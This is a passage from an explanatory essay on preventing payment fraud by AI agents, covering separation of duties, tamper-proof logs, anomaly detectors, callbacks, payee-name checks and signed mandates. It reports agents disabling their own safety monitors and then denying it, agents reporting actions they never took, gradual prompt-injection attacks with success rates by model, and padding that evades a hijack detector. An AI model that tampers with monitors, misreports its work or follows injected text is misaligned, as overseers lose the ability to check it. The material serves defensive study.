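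Errors can be highly correlated even between models from different leading developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If two reviewers each missed 20% of false invoices and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average for the three models, both would miss the same 16.3% of false invoices, so the second reviewer would add little.

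That figure is only an illustration, because a forecasting error is different from a missed fraud. An unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even among people who think independently. The human range comes from other research that used different questions, and the OpenAI model was GPT-4o, which is now old. None of these three studies tested models on invoices, so to find r for its own reviewers, a firm would have to give both of them the same set of known frauds and count the ones both missed.

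### Adding agents without dividing authority

A second agent can make fraud easier if it can act alone. Suppose the pump firm has two agents that handle invoices, each approves 20% of false ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must approve a payment, a thief who sends a false invoice to both succeeds 4% of the time. If either can pay alone, the thief succeeds 36% of the time, because he only needs to deceive one of them.

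*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) calls the first arrangement authority separation and the second authority replication. The paper examines 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. It identifies the smallest group of people and agents that could carry out each of 599 sensitive operations, such as reading a credentials file.

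Codex has settings in which some operations need approval from the user or a second model. Under these settings, the main agent could carry out 53% of the operations alone. Under Full Access, it could carry out all of them alone. The system as a whole could carry out almost the same operations in both cases (597 compared with 599), so Full Access mainly removed the need for a second party's approval.

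These products also let an agent start helper agents. In Codex, each helper had the same authority as the agent that started it. In OpenCode, even a helper meant only for exploring code could carry out all 537 operations open to the main agent. Adding either kind of helper increased the number of agents that could act alone without adding any checks.

Gemini CLI came closer to segregation of duties. In its most permissive setting, the average operation needed 1.01 parties. Turning on a reviewing model raised this to 1.99 without making any operation impossible. But Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full party, even if it is careless or closely resembles the agent it reviews. Their method can therefore show that an organization has only one approver where it thought it had two, but not that two approvers are careful or independent.

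Separating duties can prevent much harm, but it also blocks some legitimate work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system that both enforced approvals outside the model and ran the agent in a restricted environment. The system cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

### Why an agent should not keep the only record

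The pump firm's monthly reconciliation is useful because its staff cannot edit the bank's statement. If an agent both queues a payment and writes the only account of what it did, there is no independent record to check that account against.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its agents, while working on internal programming jobs, had weakened the systems that monitored them. One then told the programmer that it had not done so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have been too zealous in following their instructions, or they may tend to avoid monitoring.

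Which explanation is right matters little for record-keeping. A programmer who relied on the agent's report would have believed the monitor was still running. The same would be true if the agent had made an honest mistake, like the agents in He and colleagues' tests that reported actions they had never taken. The case also shows that an agent must not be able to interfere with an independent record, because an agent that can switch off its monitor has as much control over the record as one that writes it.

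*L3M* describes a design that takes this control away from the agent. The software around the model writes the log, and the agent cannot edit it. The software saves each action to the log before carrying it out, so even an interrupted action leaves a record. The design also separates proposing a risky action from approving it. One model proposes the action and another, which has no tools of its own, judges it. An agent can grant authority to the agents it creates but never to itself.

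A log like this would expose an agent's false report of a three-way match, but not a lie in the paperwork the agent received. For example, a complete and accurate log of the Cabarrus County payment would have shown an agent following the procedure correctly.

### What has to differ between approvers

Two approvers can differ in authority, information, incentives and the model they run on. Separating their authority comes first, because the other differences don't matter if the first approver can make a payment without the second. Neither approver should be able to carry out the other's step, change the other's permissions or edit the log.

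For frauds that rely on procedural camouflage, giving one reviewer different information probably helps more than using a different model. In the earlier example, both reviewers missed 130 of 1,000 false invoices although they judged each one separately, so replacing one of them with an unrelated model that had the same documents would not have helped. If the second reviewer could also see the name of the account holder at the bank, it might miss only 5% of the camouflaged invoices instead of 80%. Together, the reviewers would then miss about 10 of the 1,000. This would work even if they ran on the same model, as long as that model could interpret the name.

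A different model is more useful when the evidence is already in the documents but one model tends to misread it, for example when a quantity is written in an unusual format. It may also help against thieves who practice on one model before they attack, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails written to fool one company's model often fooled others. A firm should test models together before choosing a pair, because the two most accurate models may not be the best at catching each other's mistakes.

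Incentives are harder to arrange for an agent than for an auditor. Seymour Cash had a revenue target, which should have made it strict about refunds, but it approved most requests. Its training to be helpful may have influenced it more than the target did. If so, a stricter job description would not have made it independent of Claudius.

The companies and people around an agent do have the familiar incentives. A company that sells both a payables agent and the agent that reviews it would rather the reviewer didn't find faults, because every rejected payment makes the payables agent look worse. The pump firm's owner could follow the Gujarat experiment by choosing the reviewer separately, paying a fee that doesn't depend on how many invoices it approves, and having someone else repeat a few of its reviews.

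## Anomaly review, surprise audits and tips

Anomaly review means searching records for transactions or actions that depart from the expected pattern. It can catch a fraud that two approvers both miss because they see only one invoice at a time. A single $950 bill for pump testing looks ordinary, but twelve in a list of the year's payments are harder to overlook, especially if nobody in the workshop remembers a test. The review usually happens after the money has gone, so it mainly limits how long a fraud can run.

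### Rules and Benford's law

The simplest reviews apply fixed rules to every payment. The pump firm's software could list any invoice that matches one already paid, any supplier whose bank account also appears in the payroll records, and any supplier whose small bills add up to more than the clerk may approve. The first rule would catch a second bill for the same seals. The second would catch a workshop manager who had a shell company paid into their salary account, but not one who used a cousin's account. The third would flag the pump testing, but also nearly every honest supplier the firm uses regularly.

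Statistical checks need a description of what is normal instead of a description of the fraud. The best known uses Benford's law, which concerns the first digits of figures that range widely in size, such as a company's payments. In many such collections, the share of figures that begin with the digit d is close to:

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of the figures therefore begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. For example, an amount that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from $1,000 to $2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from $9,000 to $10,000, so it begins with 9 for much less time than it begins with 1.

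If the pump firm's 3,000 honest invoices follow the law, about 137 of them begin with 9, and that number typically varies by about 11 in either direction by chance. If someone who knows that the clerk can approve up to $1,000 adds 60 false bills of between $900 and $999, the total rises to about 197, far more than chance would explain. But the workshop manager's twelve bills of $950 would raise it only to about 149, which could happen in any honest year.

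Benford's law can therefore reveal a repeated pattern but not one isolated false bill. An unusual count can have innocent explanations, such as a regular supplier whose standard order costs $940. Some honest records don't follow the law at all, such as those of a firm that buys the same few parts at the same prices all year.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. It has a test that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. The table shows the result, and how it changes if camouflage cuts the detection rate to 30%.

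| Share of frauds the test catches | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Share of alerts that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 6 | About 1,000 | 0.6% |

Even with the better test, about 98% of alerts are false because honest payments far outnumber frauds. When fraudsters camouflage their payments, staff still get the same thousand false alerts, but the test flags only a third as many frauds.

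The review may still be worth its cost. At $6 per alert, checking them all costs about $6,000, while six frauds of $8,400 total $50,400. Review is harder to justify for tiny payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, which covers agents that buy online services, the median payment was $0.007, so a $1 review by a person would cost 143 times as much as the payment. Running the benchmark's detectors on its test traffic would have cost $138 to protect $18 of payments. Checking each payment this way would begin to break even at a median payment of about five cents.

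A company can reduce false alerts by running a second test on whatever the first one flags. *From Noise to Signal (2026)* describes LogRAG, a system in which a language model rechecks log entries that another detector flagged as abnormal. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 16 frauds and 10 honest payments would remain. But the second test can't catch a camouflaged fraud that the first one missed.

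Running several tests side by side has the opposite effect. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, seven detectors each set to flag 10% of honest traffic would together have sent 47% of it for review.

### Why reviewers miss rare frauds

Someone still has to review the alerts, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If a reviewer missed 30% of frauds, they would catch about 13 of the 18 in the example, and about 4 of the 6 camouflaged ones.

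The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. These are all visual searches, so the effect may be larger or smaller when someone reads invoices.

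*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search (2007)* offers a more hopeful explanation. People who rarely see a target start to answer faster, and many of their misses disappear when they can correct their last answer. A payments office could therefore let reviewers reopen an alert they have just dismissed.

Other obvious remedies have not worked reliably. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review experiments on several of them in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results.

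Planting more targets did help. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. They found more of the real targets when the experimenters added 50 images with known targets and told them afterward whether they had been right. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem less rare, and that the feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

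Airport security already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The pump firm could plant false invoices among the real ones, which would also let it measure what share its reviewers catch. However, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped only when they closely resembled the real ones, so practice with duplicate bills might not help a reviewer notice a changed bank account.

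### What the fraud examiners' figures can show

ACFE's 2026 study compares organizations that had a particular control when the fraud happened with organizations that did not.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% lower | 9 and 16 months |
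| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% lower | 8 and 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% lower | 8 and 12 months |
| Fraud hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% lower | 12 and 17 months |

These are associations, so an organization that introduces surprise audits should not expect its losses to halve. All 18 controls in the study were associated with lower losses, including employee support programs, for which the difference was 36%. These programs don't examine payments. They may reduce the financial pressure that leads some people to steal, but a more likely reason for much of the difference is that well-run organizations tend to have many controls at once. For the same reason, adding the percentages would not give the combined effect of several controls.

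A control can even lower the median loss without reducing any theft. Suppose five companies each suffer one fraud, with losses of $10,000, $40,000, $70,000, $150,000 and $400,000. Without data monitoring, only the three largest are detected, and their median is $150,000. With monitoring, all five are detected and the median falls to $70,000, although the thieves took the same amount. These are also the two medians in the table.

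Organization size alone probably doesn't explain the 53% gap in losses. Only 17% of organizations with fewer than 100 employees had proactive data monitoring, compared with 58% of larger ones, but the median loss was nearly the same in the smallest organizations ($126,000) as in the largest ($123,000). These comparisons share the study's sampling limits, especially the instruction to report only one's largest case.

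### Randomized audits in Indonesia

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who gets audited. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports such an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but some villages in the experiment were told before they started building that they were certain to be audited.

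To measure theft, engineers took samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken compared this estimate with what the village said it had spent. Making an audit certain cut the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28%.

This is good evidence that audits can reduce theft, but the amount of missing money fell by less than a third. The villages also knew that the auditors were coming, so the experiment did not measure the effect of surprise audits. Some corruption also seems to have changed form, because officials in audited villages gave more project jobs to their relatives. Seymour Cash had a similar result when discounts fell but refunds rose.

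Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves, by inviting more of them to meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average this had little effect. Villagers at these meetings hear the officials' figures but cannot tell from them how much gravel is under the road.

### Looking for anomalies in agents' logs

An AI agent can leave a much fuller record than a village official. The software around it can log every document it opens and every tool call it makes, and a company can examine the full log instead of a sample. Researchers have begun to build detectors for such records, and one category in the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents (2026)* covers methods that look for departures from an agent's normal behaviour.

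The false-alert problem is severe here too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested several detectors on 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work. In many of them, an attacker had taken control of the agent through prompt injection. One detector, which used tool names and features such as the number of steps, had an AUROC of 0.879, so it would score a random hijacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time.

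The researchers calculated that if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, the detector would raise 203 alerts in 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 would be correct. At the rate of fraud in the earlier example, 20 in 100,000, it would raise about 19,200 false alerts for every 15 correct ones. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Shares that high hide how large a proportion of alerts would be false when attacks are rare.

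A detector also has to cope with change. A payables clerk does much the same job each month, but a firm can give its agent new tools and a new skill file at any time. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, so that none were familiar, the share of harmless sessions that the same detector flagged rose from 19% to 66%. For a more complex detector, it rose from 4.5% to 74%, but training that detector with some tool names missing largely prevented the rise.

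None of the detectors trained on the first collection of records did better than chance on a second, made up of recorded sessions from AgentDojo. A detector that read all the text in a session scored 0.999 on the first collection but 0.52 on the second, about the same as guessing. Its high score apparently came from learning phrases peculiar to how the researchers' source had generated the data. A firm that buys a detector with an excellent test score should therefore try it on its own agents before trusting its alerts.

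Attackers may also be able to make their sessions look normal. In the first collection, hijacked sessions tended to contain shorter tool results, and the first detector relied on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each malicious text, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer texts would still have fooled the agents, but padding alone seems unlikely to make an attack useless.

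What a company logs matters as much as how it searches the log. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) found that a detector given little more than tool names and response lengths had an AUROC of 0.64, while one that used the text of the requests and responses reached 0.89. The pump firm's log should therefore record each payment along with the account number the agent paid and where that number came from. The 0.89 may be somewhat high, because all the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the detector could have partly learned to recognize the model.

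### Comparing actions with the request

Another approach checks whether each action serves the principal's request, regardless of what the agent usually does. A monitor called AlignmentCheck has a language model read what the user asked for and what the agent has done, then judge whether the newest step serves some other purpose. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on either of Abbasi and colleagues' collections.

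At a 2% attack rate, though, only about one in ten of its alerts would be right if it ran on an open model from Meta. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about one in three would be right on AgentDojo, but only one in nineteen on the synthetic records. *TrajAD (2026)* also reports that general-purpose models struggle to tell faulty agent sessions from normal ones.

A more basic limit of this approach is that it can miss invoice fraud. Cabarrus County wanted to pay its contractor, so a monitor that compared an agent's payment with the county's request would have found nothing wrong.

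*Agentic Commerce Bench* suggests how common such blind spots may be. Its detectors flagged 6.5% of harmless sessions, and they flagged no larger a share for 8 of 20 kinds of fraud or other harm. They caught every session in which a seller exploited retries to collect twice, because a duplicate charge is easy to define. But they flagged only 3% of sessions in which a genuine seller charged between 15% and 70% too much. Honest prices in the simulation also varied, and about one honest purchase in seven cost over 15% more than the quoted price. Each kind of fraud had only 23 to 46 test sessions, so small differences in detection rates mean little.

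### Changing what counts as normal

A patient thief can try to change the baseline. Suppose the seal supplier raises its price by 2% a month, and the pump firm's software flags any price more than 10% above the average of the previous three months. The price is never more than about 4% above that average, so the software never flags it. After a year the firm is paying $178 for a seal that used to cost $140.

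The pump firm could solve this by comparing each bill with a price the supplier cannot easily change, such as the one agreed at the start of the year. *Agentic Commerce Bench* recommends using the seller's advertised price, because a seller who raises that has to raise it for every buyer. In its tests, detectors with limits based on each agent's normal spending caught 89% of the sessions in which payments crept upward, about half of those in which someone split a large payment into small ones, and none of those that spread the money among different payees.

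Attackers can change an agent's behavior gradually, just as they can change a price. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single message that told an agent to put the attacker's task first with a series of texts that led the agent to do so in plausible steps.

| Model | Single message succeeded | Gradual attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
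| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The gradual attacks were also better disguised, and the attacker could adapt them to the agent's responses, so their slow pace may not explain all the extra successes. In another test, product descriptions in an online shop slowly steered an agent away from its instruction to buy cheaply. This worked against GPT-5.1 in 73.7% of cases. A filter for malicious instructions cut that to 7.8%, so some gradual attacks still contain text that a filter can recognize. The filter helped much less when the attacker had planted false preferences in the agent's long-term memory, cutting the success rate only from 51.3% to 38.5%.

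A firm has to compare an agent's work across weeks or months to notice a slow change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* notes that the usual software for deploying agents does not keep the long-term baselines this requires. Even complete session logs may be of little use for this until someone builds a way to compare them.

### Repeating an agent's work

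Mandatory vacation exposes frauds that need constant attention, such as lapping, because someone else has to do the absent employee's work. A firm can check AI agents in a similar way by having a different agent redo a sample of one agent's finished work and comparing the results. This is cheaper than sending a bookkeeper away for two weeks, and the firm can do it every night.

A sample may miss the fraud. If the pump firm rechecks a random 5% of its invoices, it has a 5% chance of including any particular false invoice. If the fraudster sends twelve false invoices, the chance of including at least one is 46%.

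The second agent should also start afresh, with a clean copy of the instructions and records it fetches itself from the bank or the supplier. Rita Crundwell's earlier absences exposed nothing because whoever filled in for her used the list of accounts she had chosen. Similarly, a second agent that loads its predecessor's notes and altered skill file is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

Deterrence carries over less well to AI agents. Olken's audits worked because officials expected someone to examine their roads and feared what would follow. A company can retrain or replace an agent that makes a bad payment, but this is more like a repair than a punishment, and a copy that starts each task with no memory cannot learn from an audit of the previous task. Audits can still deter the people around the agent. A supplier who knows that the pump firm repeats 5% of its invoice checks has a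 reason not to pad the bill, and an employee who knows this has a reason not to tamper with the skill file.

### Agents as sources of tips

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Apart from management review, no other method, including automated monitoring, uncovered more than 5%. The frauds found by automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips.

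More than half of the tips came from employees. They notice things that aren't in the ledger, such as a colleague who never lets anyone else open the post. If an agent replaces the payables clerk, the firm loses someone who might have noticed fraud, so it matters whether the agent will report what it sees.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,300 crude injections that people had written for a contest. They told two models to summarize the emails and raise a security alert about anything suspicious. Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8% of the injected emails, while SecAlign, the version with extra training to resist injection, flagged only 54.6%. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, so a firm that measured only the attack success rate would have rated them equally, even though SecAlign left about 1,950 attacks unreported and Llama about 440.

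The training may have taught SecAlign to ignore suspicious text. That protects the current task, but the firm doesn't learn that someone is trying to deceive it, and the attacker can try again elsewhere. The ability to report an attack therefore needs its own test, which should include honest emails. If an agent reports 1% of those, its good tips will be hard to find among its false alerts, as with any other detector.

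ACFE recommends training people to recognize fraud, but after allowing for how common training was in its study, tips from employees were only about 1.2 times as likely where there was training. ACFE says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that led to detection, because 71% of employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organizations in the study trained their employees, so we would expect about that share of tips to come from trained staff even if training made no difference.

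### Complaints from suppliers and customers

Customers provided 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%, so together they uncovered roughly one fraud in seven, almost as many as internal audit. They are especially useful against fraud hidden in routine procedure because they may know the fact that the victim's procedures don't check. In Cabarrus County, for example, only the contractor could tell that it hadn't been paid.

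This protection depends on who reads the complaint. Suppose the pump firm's agent has paid $8,400 to a thief's account and also answers suppliers' emails. When the seal supplier emails to ask for its money, the agent looks up the invoice, finds a payment to the account on file, and replies that the firm has already paid. The reply matches all the firm's records. Dixon's officials had a similar problem when they took their questions about missing money to Crundwell.

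Complaints about payments should therefore reach a person, or at least an agent that had no part in the original payment and cannot close the complaint by itself. Recording which supplier each complaint concerns also helps. The agents in the simulated online market could not link returned goods to suppliers, and kept buying from suppliers who had cheated them.

Some frauds produce no complaints. A shell company has no reason to object when the pump firm pays it for imaginary tests, and neither does a supplier who overcharges. Some complaints are also part of a fraud, such as when a stranger claims that an invoice is unpaid and supplies a new account number. A complaint is a good reason for the firm to check where its money went, but the firm should not rely on it to decide where to send the next payment.

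## Callback verification

Callback verification means confirming a request through a channel obtained independently of that request. When an email asks the pump firm to pay its seal supplier at a new account, the clerk can phone the supplier before anyone edits the vendor master file. Unlike most audits, a callback happens before the money is sent. It can also establish who owns the new account, which the invoice, purchase order and receiving report don't show.

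A callback works only if three conditions hold:

1. The channel comes from a source that the requester does not control.
2. The person or system at the other end knows the fact in question.
3. The answer covers the exact payee, amount or action.

### How callbacks go wrong

A callback verifies nothing if the clerk calls a number given in the email, because a thief who wrote the email will answer the phone. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities*, an alert to sellers about fake purchase orders, advises calling the company's main line instead. A video call that the requester arranges has the same flaw, as Arup discovered, and so does an incoming phone call. The bank J.P. Morgan warns that thieves who know a company uses callbacks may phone first, so that staff think they have already done the check.

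A thief who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox is harder to catch. Replies to the supplier's usual address reach the thief, so the clerk has to phone the number on file. The call can still fail if it reaches someone at the supplier who doesn't know whether the change is genuine. In one of J.P. Morgan's examples, an employee phones a supplier's accounts department, which refers the question to the chief financial officer's email. The thief controls that mailbox and approves the change.

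An otherwise sound callback can also fail if the clerk asks a vague question. Suppose the seal supplier really has changed banks, but a thief has intercepted its letter and altered the account number. If the clerk asks whether the supplier has changed banks, the supplier will truthfully say yes. The clerk should instead ask the supplier to read out the new account number.

Calling the number on file won't catch a fraud if the thief has already changed that number. A thief could ask the pump firm to update the supplier's phone number in March and its bank account in April, and the firm's call to confirm the new account would then reach the thief. A new phone number therefore needs the same check as a new bank account.

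The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends "secondary channels and/or two-factor authentication" to verify changes in account information. This is looser than the three conditions, since the video call at Arup would also count as a secondary channel. The alert reports 305,033 incidents and $55.5 billion in what the FBI calls exposed losses between October 2013 and December 2023, but gives no figure for how many frauds callbacks prevented. The case for callbacks is based on reasoning and on individual thefts that a phone call would have stopped.

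### When an honest request and a false one look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that in some cases no reader, however careful, can replace the phone call.

An email telling the pump firm's agent that the seal supplier has changed banks could come from the supplier or from a thief. The email and its attached forms could be identical in both cases, as could everything else the agent can use, including its memory, the firm's records and the results of any checks it has made.

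Let p be the probability that the agent changes the account when it receives this material. Because the material is the same, p is the same in both situations. The agent therefore commits the fraud with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p, and the two errors always add up to one:

p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors must have a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always responds to the same material in the same way will either approve the fraudulent request every time or block the honest supplier every time. Training it to be more suspicious lowers the chance of approving a fraudulent request but raises the chance of blocking an honest supplier by the same amount. The proof applies equally to a human clerk and to a model much more capable than today's.

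The two errors can have different costs. The pump firm has 30 account changes a year and one $8,400 theft every four years, so accepting every request costs it an average of $2,100 a year. If blocking an honest change costs $50 in delay and extra work, blocking every request costs about $1,490 a year. Any mixture of the two policies costs something in between. Phoning every supplier costs only $180 a year, if the calls always give the right answer.

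The call does better, even if it is imperfect, because its results differ between honest and false requests. If a callback confirms 95% of honest requests and 2% of false ones, and the agent acts only on confirmed requests, it carries out 2% of the false requests and blocks 5% of the honest ones. The two error rates add up to 7% instead of 100%, an improvement of 93 percentage points, which is the gap between the two confirmation rates. A call to the number in the email confirms honest and false requests equally often, so the gap is zero. The same was true of the extra paperwork that Cabarrus County requested from its impostor.

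The theorem doesn't establish how often such identical pairs arise, which depends on what an agent can verify and what an attacker can fake. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each kind of verification covers only some claims and attackers can keep inventing others. They do not measure how common it is now. The outlook is fairly good for bank details, since some bank always has a record of whose name is on an account. But if a mechanic bills for 40 hours, the mechanic may be the only person to ask.

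### Checking the name on the account

Several countries now let payers check that name with the receiving bank. Britain's Confirmation of Payee service compares the name and account details the payer enters with the name on the account. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) explains that the regulator required the six largest banking groups to offer the check in 2019 and then extended the requirement to about 400 more firms. Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* (2026) reports that the bank was fined because its UK arm missed the deadline by 14 months, which left £6.9 billion in payments unprotected.

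The regulator found that accidental payments to the wrong account had fallen. It also found "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of some scams in which people send money to a fraudster, and some evidence that firms with the check were receiving less stolen money while firms without it were receiving more. This could mean that the check works, but thieves may also have opened their accounts at firms without it. If they did, comparing the two groups of firms would exaggerate the fall in total fraud.

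Later research has not settled the matter. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) assessed Britain's rules on reimbursing victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures, but not Confirmation of Payee.

The European Union's newer equivalent, verification of payee, began on October 5, 2025, and 2,785 payment providers had joined by early November, according to nocash.ro's *EPC's Verification of Payee scheme* (2025). That figure doesn't measure how much fraud the service prevents. In Australia, where a similar check is a year old, IT Brief Australia reports that customers of one institution abandoned more than 570,000 payments after the name did not match. People evidently pay attention to the warning, but a misspelled name can also trigger it, so many of those payments may have been legitimate.

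A payment can be fraudulent even when the account name matches the payee's. The accounts that took Facebook's and Google's money would have passed a name check, and so would Rita Crundwell's secret account in Dixon's name. A shell company passes too, because its account is in its own name. The check also doesn't test whether the firm owes the money or whether the price is fair.

The check can miss payments that companies send in bulk. One respondent told the British regulator that customers were reporting significant fraud through bulk payment files, which many businesses use to pay their suppliers. The pump firm could avoid this by checking each account when adding it to the vendor master file, rather than when making a payment.

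An AI agent could run the check itself. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve introduced a payee name tool for financial institutions in January 2026, and that account checks are moving into treasury software and APIs, which let one program query another. The pump firm's agent should send the supplier's name from the vendor master file, not the name on the invoice. Otherwise a thief can put any company's name on the invoice and pass the check with that company's account.

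Close matches are a weak point. Under the European scheme, a bank that finds a minor difference in the name reports a close match and provides the account holder's full name, according to PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026). The payer then decides what to do. An agent that has just read a thief's explanation for the difference may decide badly, so the firm's software should hold the payment until a person reviews it.

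### Signed payment mandates

A bank can confirm who owns an account but not whether a firm authorized an agent to pay it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address the authorization problem with digital signatures. The signer signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used and that nobody has altered the document since.

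Suppose the pump firm's agent buys 60 seals by card from an online shop while the finance manager is at work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

1. The shop signs a checkout that contains the details of the purchase.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the card. Both contain a hash, a short code calculated from the checkout, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
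3. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the purchase to the finance manager, who approves it.
4. The company that holds the card details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate and takes the money.

If the finance manager will be away, they can sign "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as a budget, and contain the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates, and the shop and the payment companies check that the purchase stays within the limits.

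| Signature | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's, on the checkout | The shop offered this purchase on these terms | That the goods exist or the price is fair |
| The user's, on a final mandate | The user's key approved this exact purchase | That the user read it or knew the facts behind it |
| The user's, on an open mandate | The user's key approved these limits for this agent | That the user would want everything the limits allow |
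| The agent's, on a final mandate | The agent with that key chose this purchase | Why it did so, or whether someone misled it |

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that AP2 also lets a trusted company that provides agents sign for its users. That signature proves only that the company vouches for the user's approval.

A mandate records exactly what was approved, so nobody can reuse a signature for $8,400 to approve $84,000. But *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that mandates do not constrain how the agent reaches its decision. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the user's limits to contain the damage. Those limits help only if someone sets them. The sample code for purchases made while the user is absent lists permitted payees and a range of amounts, but the sample for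 purchases made with the user present leaves the limits empty. The empty limits matter less if the user reads each purchase before approving it.

AP2 mandates would not have prevented the Cabarrus County fraud, because an official who believed the impostor would have signed a payment to the new account, and every signature would have been valid. AP2 started with card payments, and its overview lists bank transfers only as a future addition.

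Signatures could do more against forged approvals, such as the fake user messages that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) proposes signing the text an agent receives so that software can verify its source and detect changes. A thief without the finance manager's key could then not forge the manager's permission, but a genuine instruction from a deceived manager would still get through.

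### Asking the principal

Many agents ask their principal for permission before they take a risky step. OpenAI's safeguard against leaks from ChatGPT, for instance, can show the user the exact information before it is sent. If ordinary software writes the permission request, neither an outsider nor a misled agent can change its wording.

Checking with the principal helps only if the principal knows the answer. The pump firm's finance manager knows whether the firm wants 60 seals, but not who owns the supplier's new account. If the manager approves the account change after reading the same email as the agent, the approval adds no evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

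People also approve requests they could have judged correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that its programming agent's users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users do reject 39% of the agent's plans, but they may simply prefer a different approach.

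An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This is what we would expect if seeing many harmless requests leads people to stop reading them.

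Anthropic also gave the commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it let through, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an accountant with real money at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with the classifier. Programming commands often look dangerous in themselves, but a transfer to a thief looks like any other transfer, so a classifier with no information about the account would probably do much worse with payments.

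In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A clerk makes the same mistake by treating "yes, we changed banks" as confirmation of a particular account number.

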